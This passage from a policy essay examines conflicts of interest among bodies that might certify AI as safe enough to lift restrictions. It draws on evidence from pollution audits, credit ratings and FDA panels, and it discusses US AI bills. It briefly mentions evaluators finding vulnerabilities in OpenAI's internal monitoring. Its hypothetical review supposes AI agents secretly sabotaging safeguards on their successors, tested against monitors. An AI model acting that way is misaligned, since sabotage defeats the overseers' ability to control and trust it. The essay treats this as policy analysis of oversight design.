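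These findings were embarrassing for the company that had invited METR in. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its code or the instructions it gave the AI models it used. Cotra says that a careful reader's interpretation of the evidence should be "about as good as mine", which was not true of the November report on Anthropic. The subject probably made openness easier, because a description of what agents did during a break-in helps competitors less than data on how a company trains its best models.

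OpenAI continued to give METR access afterward. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. This is only modest evidence that evaluators can be blunt without losing access, because OpenAI had a strong reason to appear cooperative after such a public failure.

METR could deal with several of its conflicts by itself. It could buy its own tokens, which would end a financial benefit, and refuse money from funds that hold AI wealth. It could also move out of Constellation and keep staff with close personal ties away from particular assessments, though it would lose some expertise. But it can't give itself the right to enter Anthropic or to publish what it finds there. This dependence on access is therefore METR's most serious conflict when it judges whether an AI is ready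 for a restriction to be lifted. A company that wanted the restriction lifted would be pleased to hear that its AI was ready, and METR would need that company's permission to come back. That pushes METR toward lifting restrictions, whereas accelerationists fear a bias toward keeping them.

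## What have other fields learned about certifiers with a stake?

Many certifiers have a stake in their own verdicts. Factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and drug companies employ some of the doctors who advise on approving drugs. Researchers have measured how such ties affect the verdicts, and in a few cases have tested a remedy. Most of this work concerns money rather than strongly held beliefs, which are the more likely source of bias in AI safety organizations.

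### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed a false report. Yet plants said they could buy an audit for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

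Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover real measurements.
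3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old rules and found that many of the audit readings there were false. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that share by 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement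 did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. (The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator punished large violations hardest and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

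The researchers introduced the new rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a low fee may invent readings even if someone else assigns the work, and an auditor who needs the plant to hire him again will want a reputation for leniency.

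Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose.

### When the regulator picks the accountant

The closest thing to a replication comes from South Korea, where the regulator chooses the auditor for some companies. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found significantly lower discretionary accruals at those companies. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates, which makes them easy to inflate.

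Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods when the regulator chose the auditor and periods when it did not. This is safer than comparing different companies, since those a regulator singles out may already differ from the rest. They found no improvement in accruals, in the hours auditors worked or in how often auditors qualified their opinions when the regulator chose.

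Korea extended the system in 2019. A company now chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* links the change to better reporting, mainly because companies did less to smooth their profits from year to year. Companies complained about the expense. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2022, partly because a related reform required longer audits.

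Two differences from Gujarat may explain why the Korean results are less consistent. Korean companies still paid the auditor the regulator chose for them. Accounts are also harder to check than smoke. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can look up a company's true profit, so researchers have to infer manipulation from indirect signs. Deciding whether a superintelligence would be safe is closer to judging profit than to measuring smoke, although a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests behind the decision.

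### Who pays for a bond rating?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, then, issuers paid Moody's but not S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether payment affects ratings. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one charging issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which they estimate saved the issuer $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring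 in higher fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to have the most effect.

But payment may also have given the agencies better information, because an issuer with a contract has more reason to show an agency its private figures. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became better and quicker at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones. The issuer-paid agencies also tended to give their more optimistic ratings to companies that later earned higher profits. Both explanations could be partly right. A company with weak credit gains most from a lenient agency, but may also gain most from proving that it is sounder than it looks.

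More recent evidence points to bias in favour of valuable clients. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied companies whose borrowing costs rise automatically when their rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise those costs, especially if the companies were among the agency's most profitable clients. This continued after the agencies' legal settlements with the US government.

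Returning to investor-paid ratings would not remove the conflict, because investors have stakes too. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts. The students gave a company higher ratings if an important client of the agency would profit from the company's success, and lower ones if the client had bet against it. They were less biased when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to examine the rating closely. Students are not professional analysts, but the worry is realistic. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, for falsely stating that it did not know which way its clients had bet.

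Ratings that few people see may be less reliable for the same reason. Bloomberg Law's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that private ratings, which agencies do not publish, systematically understate the risk of the investments they cover. Two of the agencies told The Royal Gazette that they use the same methods to rate private and public debt, and one of them, Morningstar, called the study's conclusions "severely flawed".

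### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compares 15,739 votes that 1,379 panel members cast between 1997 and 2011 with the financial interests they had reported. It gives the odds that members with various ties would vote for a company's drug, relative to members with no ties. The last column converts these odds into probabilities, assuming that a member with no ties votes for the drug half the time.

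| Member's financial ties | Relative odds | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| The drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board of the drug's maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure of 1.16 is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) also reports that members who had taken fees from both sides were less likely to vote for the drug than members with no ties. An expert paid by several rivals may have little reason to favour any one of them. The result for advisory boards is harder to interpret, because a company tends to invite experts who already admire its products, and they might have voted the same way without the money.

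Other researchers have found weaker effects. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes a paper by Joseph Golec and James Cooper in which panels with conflicted members recommended approval 70 percent of the time and panels without them 69 percent. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), by Cooper and a co-author, reports that after a law effectively kept conflicted experts off the panels, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. The law was meant to protect the public from experts who were too friendly to drug companies, but it seems to have removed some of the tougher judges.

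An earlier version of that study, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, is more relevant to safety organizations. It found stronger evidence that votes depended on a member's expertise or association with an advocacy group than that they depended on financial ties. These characteristics could make a member more likely to vote for or against approval.

Certifiers can also have indirect financial ties through advocacy groups. FDA panels normally include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined these representatives' ties at 234 meetings. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group had taken money from the maker of the drug under review. These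 ties were often not disclosed at the meetings, and only about 2 percent of the space on the FDA's form is for such "Other Involvements". The study did not test whether the money affected any votes. A safety group whose donors own AI shares has the same kind of indirect tie, which would not appear on a form about personal income.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is inexpensive, and nobody has to give anything up. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that it can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the researchers disclosed this, people discounted the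 advice, but not by enough, and the advisers exaggerated more.

Suppose the jar holds $20 (these figures are invented). Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the other person takes off $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28. The other person is more suspicious and takes off $3, but still guesses $25, which is further from the true amount.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because the disclosure makes them feel entitled to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in further experiments and found that each could make advice more biased.

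Other researchers' results are mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used jars of coins too, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In some other experiments, disclosure helped when advisers faced penalties or the people they advised got feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of the favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is good, because most biased experts believe what they say.

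These experiments test private advice to someone who can't find out the answer any other way. A public certifier also has expert readers, who may be able to check the evidence if they can see it. Disclosure also makes research possible. Pham-Kanter could compare panel members' votes with their interests only because members had to report those interests.

### Is a conviction a conflict of interest?

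None of these studies directly covers a certifier who takes no money from anyone with a stake but has argued for twenty years that the product is dangerous. A Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, faced a similar question in 2005 when he ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. He thought the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to their research, were more biased than the company's highly paid experts.

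Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to show where they think this reasoning goes wrong. They propose three tests for a conflict of interest:

- A person could, at least in theory, get rid of it. A scientist can sell shares in a company but can't undo her training.
- It pushes judgement in a consistent direction, as company funding does.
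- Its influence can spread far beyond one person. Tobacco companies' money distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke.

They argue that a viewpoint fails these tests, and warn that removing people for their views can serve one side. They cite an analysis of FDA panels that had excluded members for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the FDA had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug.

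Those who would exclude people with strong published positions can reply that such people could damage their reputations by changing their minds. The public also has little reason to accept a finding it could have predicted from knowing who made it. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a report on the FDA's panels, treated "intellectual bias" as a danger in its own right, though it focused much more on money. *Understanding “interests”*, a more recent review of conflicts of interest in medicine, reports growing evidence that beliefs, career ambitions and the wish to impress colleagues can all cause problems, but acknowledges that researchers have studied these less than money.

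Official rules differ on which interests count as conflicts. According to *Beyond Money*, the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's General Medical Council cover only financial conflicts. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes a broader code for the panels that write clinical guidelines for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The interests it covers include a clear opinion reached through research, a public statement that might seem to prejudge the evidence, and a post in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. By that standard, nearly every prominent figure in AI safety, as well as Marc Andreessen, has an interest to declare.

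Bero and Grundy's definition is too lenient on organizations. They say that nobody can predict which way an intellectual interest will push, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a question. But once she has taken a side, the direction is obvious, and an organization that recruits people who share her view will lean the same way. If one large funder supports many such organizations, it can spread a conviction through a field much as company money does. The first test is also odd, because people who rely on a judgement are no safer if its bias can't be removed.

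Their remedy is more persuasive than their definition. For a panel that awards research grants, they would choose members with contrasting opinions and ask each to state their position in writing. Fewer than half could have financial conflicts, the chair could have none, and members would sit out any decision in which they had a financial stake. In its policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly reserves the term "conflict of interest" for people who could gain personally from a report, and tells those who choose the authors to balance strong views against one another.

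This approach keeps expertise that exclusion would lose, but it has had little testing. Bero and Grundy's panel is hypothetical, and whoever appoints a real one has to decide which views to include. A balanced panel may also fail to agree. In 2023, people worried about AI risk and sceptics debated it for eight weeks without reaching agreement.

### How good is the evidence for each safeguard?

The table lists the main safeguards from the best tested to the least.

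| Safeguard | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and spot checks together | Money | Strong: a large randomized experiment, though in one Indian state |
| Keeping out experts with ties to one company only | Money | Moderate: a large study of past votes, but a broad exclusion cost expertise |
| Having users pay instead of the company | Money | Mixed: stricter ratings, perhaps with less information |
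| Having a regulator choose the certifier | Money | Mixed: Korean studies disagree |
| Disclosure alone | Money and conviction | Mixed: some experiments found that it made advice worse |
| A legal duty to admit the certifier | Access | Weak: only indirect evidence from Gujarat |
| A panel with opposing views | Conviction | Weak: mostly argument and custom |

In Gujarat, the law required plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment submitted nothing in a typical year, some because they had shut down or said the requirement did not apply to them. The new rules gave auditors better incentives and made them more honest about the plants they entered, but did not get them into significantly more plants.

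Some safeguards are missing from the table because none of these studies isolates their effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends several that finance already uses, including public registers of conflicts and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. It also recommends limits on selling other services to the same client, which the United States imposed on accountants after the Enron scandal. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says those limits have worked so far, but notes that rating agencies still have large side businesses. In 2015 Moody's earned $1.2 billion from other services and $2.3 billion from ratings. Such rules are sensible, but Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve one plant, and that did not stop the false reports.

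Repeating a measurement in a spot check can expose an error whether the certifier took a bribe, wanted to be invited back or sincerely expected a different result. The engineers in Gujarat did not need to know why a reading was wrong. Spot checks work only where there is something to measure again, and only if the person repeating the measurement does not share the first certifier's reason for getting it wrong.

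## What part should safety organizations play in certifying readiness?

Certifying readiness involves four jobs: writing the conditions for lifting the restriction, producing evidence about them, judging whether the evidence meets them, and deciding whether to lift the restriction. A conflict of interest does more damage in the final decision than in testing, because a second team can expose a biased tester by repeating the test, but nobody can rerun a decision to allow superintelligence.

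### The four jobs

Safety researchers have spent years working out how an AI system might fool the people testing it, so conditions written without their help would probably leave gaps. But they might write conditions no system could meet, if only because people who study a risk can always think of one more thing to rule out. Legislators could guard against this by asking anyone who proposes a condition to describe a possible system that would satisfy it, since a condition no system could satisfy amounts to a permanent ban. Standards bodies, AI developers and engineers who certify aircraft could share the drafting. Developers would quickly spot an impossible condition, though they would also be tempted to suggest conditions their current models already meet.

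Safety organizations can do the least harm when they produce evidence, because others can check it. They are good at finding failures, partly because they expect to find them. But they might leave out a needed comparison, as happened in the 2023 experiment on pandemic viruses, or never publish a reassuring result. Registering each test in advance, as medical researchers register trials, would make both omissions easier to notice. Government institutes, universities and commercial firms can run tests too, and developers have to supply much of the evidence because they hold the models and the records.

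It is harder to trust safety organizations to judge the evidence. Tests will miss some dangers, and safety researchers are well placed to say which. But their shared belief that AI is dangerous could decide a close case without anyone noticing, and spot checks wouldn't catch it. Statisticians and people who assess the safety of aircraft or nuclear plants could do much of this work once they had learned how AI systems behave.

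Safety organizations have the least to add to the final decision. It requires weighing the remaining risk against the benefits, and Bostrom's calculations showed that two honest people can agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to accept it. Expertise in AI doesn't settle how much risk a country should take. Elected politicians, or officials they can dismiss, should decide, because voters can hold them responsible, whereas a safety organization answers mainly to its donors.

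### Veto, seat, witness or exclusion

Legislators could give safety organizations a veto over certification, seats on a panel of people with opposing views, the right to submit evidence and criticism, or no part. The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence from developers | Independence from campaigners | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | High | Mixed, because some groups rely on AI wealth or company access | None | Poor, because the public can't dismiss them |
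| Seats on a balanced panel | High | Good if members hold no AI shares | Good if no camp can block a finding alone | Good if votes and reasons are public |
| Witnesses and critics | High if the judges can follow the evidence | Depends on who judges | Good | Good, because an official answers for the result |
| Exclusion | Low | Poor, because many of the remaining experts work for developers | Complete | Depends on who judges |

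The argument for a veto is that approving a dangerous superintelligence could kill everyone, while a delay can be ended later. But giving several groups a veto quickly makes approval very unlikely. Suppose that five bodies are each as good as the neutral body in the earlier example, which approved 80 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how many of them have to agree:

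| Rule | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 80% | 10% |
| Three of five must approve | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 74% | 0.05% |
| All five must approve | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring four of the five bodies to approve a system blocks all but about one in 2,000 dangerous systems, and lets through more than twice as many safe ones as requiring all five. If the bodies were as prone to alarm as accelerationists think safety groups are, and each approved only 20 percent of safe systems, all five would agree to approve only about one safe system in 3,000.

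The independence of the certifying bodies matters more than their number. Five groups that always made the same mistakes would be no better than one, whatever the voting rule. Safety organizations share funders, friends and assumptions, so five of them would provide much less protection than the table suggests. Members of a panel that includes sceptics and people from other fields are less likely to make the same mistakes.

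Excluding safety organizations from certification would remove the campaigners' influence, but it could also remove many of the people most likely to notice a weak test, as the experience of the FDA's panels suggests.

Campaign groups are best suited to the witness role, where they can argue as hard as they like and someone else decides whether they are right. But a critic who has seen only a redacted report can't say much about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few people on a company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A certifier could give the same access to one or two critics the campaign groups choose. Researchers at safety organizations who don't campaign could also hold seats on the panel, as long as people who doubt the danger do too.

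### AVERI's auditing scheme

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". AVERI doesn't propose a way to lift a ban, but a certifier could use much of its scheme.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with co-authors at dozens of organizations, sets out four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they can rule out any serious deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. A finding that superintelligence is safe would presumably require one of them, so even an impartial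 auditor could not have made that finding at the time.

The scheme bars a lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Payment may not depend on the result. The authors consider these rules insufficient because an auditor may still hope to be hired again, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They list insurers, pools run by a regulator and an industry levy as possibilities, but don't choose among them.

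They also want a body to audit the auditors, based on the board that the United States set up for accountants after the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat an audit. Several governments might appoint its members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing. Two of the scheme's other rules would be particularly useful for certification: auditors should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, and an audit should lapse when the system changes in an important way.

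AVERI has interests of its own. Its $7.5 million in early funding came partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder, and AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* also lists Coefficient Giving as a donor. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI helped write the paper, and those organizations could get more work if audits became compulsory. But the scheme doesn't reserve the work for nonprofits, and several of its rules would restrict organizations like these.

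Some evaluators have already agreed on an independence standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the forum's twelve members are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and former jobs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he finds gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He also says the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back.

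A longer questionnaire would easily close the first three gaps, and an evaluator who is about to join a company shouldn't review it. Evaluators could also require their large donors to disclose AI shares. Fixing the last problem would take a law giving evaluators the right to enter.

### Verifiers, inspectors and bans

Some proposals would license private "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies. Under an early version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would make a certificate valuable, so developers would look for the most lenient body unless someone else chose it for them.

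The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 draft, would apply the idea nationally. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify the verifiers (IVOs), and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue "must retain a licensed IVO". *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that the Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* reported that Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

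Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the act, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases). Competition would help if verifiers competed to be accurate, but if each developer hires its own, verifiers will compete to please developers, as auditors did in Gujarat. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

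*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need official approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Its sponsors were still asking for comments when they published an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

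Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

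| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block or approve a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government must approve it first |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The government can block it if it is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government can block it for an imminent and very large risk |
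| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Nobody can approve a superintelligence |

None of these proposals appears to reserve a seat or a veto for safety organizations, though an evaluator such as METR could seek work under several of them. All but the last would deal with one model at a time, so nobody would have to declare AI ready in general. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a restriction that someone would later have to lift. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could presumably also relax the limits, so the same agency would set the conditions, do the testing and judge the results.

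The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains two restrictions with different rules for ending them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names no one who could end the ban and gives no condition for ending it. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, so even a safe system would be illegal, as it would be under MIRI's draft treaty. Congress would have to change the law to allow such a system.

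The act would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is "up and running" and has clear rules for reviewing models. This condition concerns the agency's readiness, not the AI's. A president could shorten the pause by having officials write the rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts unfilled. A board of experts would give the agency independent scientific advice, but it's unclear from the summary who would appoint the board or whether its members could own AI shares or work for campaign groups.

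Some other bills leave the decision to Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a federal testing program to produce evidence, but leave the decisions to Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft avoided certification because most of its main provisions would have expired on their own, according to the Cato Institute.

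AI companies are about to choose their own auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline comes from the White House accord they signed in September, which is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until January to set standards for control, so they will pick their auditors before finishing the standards those auditors will presumably apply. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, even though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter accreditation.

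### A review from start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how the jobs could fit together. Suppose a law bars AI systems from running AI research unless a person approves each experiment, because the systems might secretly sabotage the safeguards on their successors. Developers want permission to replace this approval with automated monitoring.

The legislators set the conditions when they pass the law, before anyone knows which companies will meet them. Safety researchers, developers and engineers from other industries help draft them. The main condition is that the monitoring must miss fewer than one in 100 sabotage attempts. The company must also be able to stop all its AI agents within ten minutes in an unannounced drill.

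A percentage is not enough, because the result also depends on how many attempts the testers make. Suppose that the law requires 299 attempts with no misses. A monitor that misses one attempt in 100 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. But a monitor ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test with a few permitted misses does better on both counts:

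| Test | Chance of passing if the monitor misses 1 in 100 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 299 attempts, no misses allowed | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 attempts, up to 4 misses allowed | 3% | Over 99% |

The law therefore requires 1,000 attempts and allows four misses. Fixing both numbers in advance prevents the developer from stopping the test while the results look good, and prevents its critics from demanding more attempts until the monitor fails. AI may change in ways the drafters didn't foresee, so the panel that will judge the evidence can add a condition if a large majority agrees. It must publish its reasons and include a new test that a system could pass.

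Two years later a company applies. Eight accredited evaluators are available, but two drop out because one employs someone who recently worked at the company and the other employs someone with a job offer from it. A public lottery picks two of the remaining six. The law gives their staff the right to enter the company, so they don't depend on it for access the way METR now depends on Anthropic.

A levy on all large developers pays both evaluators a fixed fee, whatever they find. If the levy were a percentage of the industry's revenue, evaluators would collectively gain when AI companies grew, and might favour lifting the restriction. If it stopped when the restriction ended, they might want to keep the restriction. Legislators therefore set a fixed yearly sum that continues for three years after the decision, whatever the outcome.

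Organizations that campaign for or against restrictions can't serve as evaluators. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and grades AI companies, would have to hand one of those activities to a separate body before it could take part. Separate bodies with the same main donor may still think alike, so evaluators publish their donors' AI holdings and the campaigns those donors pay for. Campaigners can propose sabotage attempts, and the evaluators have to try each one or explain publicly why they didn't.

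Each evaluator makes 500 attempts without seeing the other's results. One finds a single miss and the other finds two, so the monitoring passes with three misses. If one had found none and the other had found 15, a third evaluator would have repeated some of the attempts to find out why their results differed.

A panel of nine then judges the evidence as a whole. Three members have argued publicly that advanced AI is very dangerous, three have argued that people exaggerate the danger, and three come from fields such as aviation safety and statistics. None of them works for a developer or a campaign group, and none owns AI shares except through broad index funds, up to a limit. A finding of readiness needs six votes, so neither camp can block one by itself, as either could if the law required seven.

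The panel votes seven to two that the conditions have been met. One of the members who think AI is very dangerous votes in favour, which is especially reassuring if that member rarely clears anything. The two dissenters argue that the company trained its monitoring on attacks much like the ones in the test. The panel publishes their dissent in full, along with the majority's reply that the monitoring also caught nearly all of the attempts the campaigners designed.

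The minister responsible has 60 days to respond. She may keep the restriction despite the panel's finding, for example because the public doesn't accept the remaining risk, but she has to give her actual reason and can't claim that the system failed. She can lift the restriction without a finding of readiness only if the legislature votes to let her. In this case she lifts it for a fifth of the company's research for one year. The certificate lapses if the company makes a major change to its AI systems or its monitoring.

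### Scoring the judges

Before voting, each panel member also estimates the chance of certain events during that year, such as an act of sabotage that the monitoring misses. Officials can score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an event that happens counted as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A lower score is better:

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
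|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The member who said 30 percent scores worse than a member who gave a lower number if nothing happens, and much better if something does. One event is almost no evidence of how good a judge is, so scores become informative only after dozens of forecasts. Also, when the panel refuses an application, nobody finds out what would have happened, so a judge who always refuses may never appear to be wrong.

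Planted cases can fill part of that gap. Each year the members could examine 20 files on AI models without knowing that researchers had built a hidden flaw into ten of the models and carefully checked the other ten. A member who rejected all 20 would catch every flaw but raise ten false alarms, and one who approved all 20 would miss ten flaws. Missed flaws and false alarms should both count when a member's term comes up for renewal. But researchers can plant only flaws that they know how to make, and a superintelligence might have others.

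### The main objections

The most practical objection is that few qualified people work outside these circles. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that dedicated evaluators of advanced AI probably employed only a few hundred people full-time, including more than 100 technical staff at Britain's government institute. If each evaluator in the hypothetical review needed 15 people, the review would occupy 39, including the panel. If conflict-of-interest rules disqualified half of a field of 300, the remaining 150 could carry out three such reviews at once. That would be enough to decide on one restriction, but probably not to license every new model.

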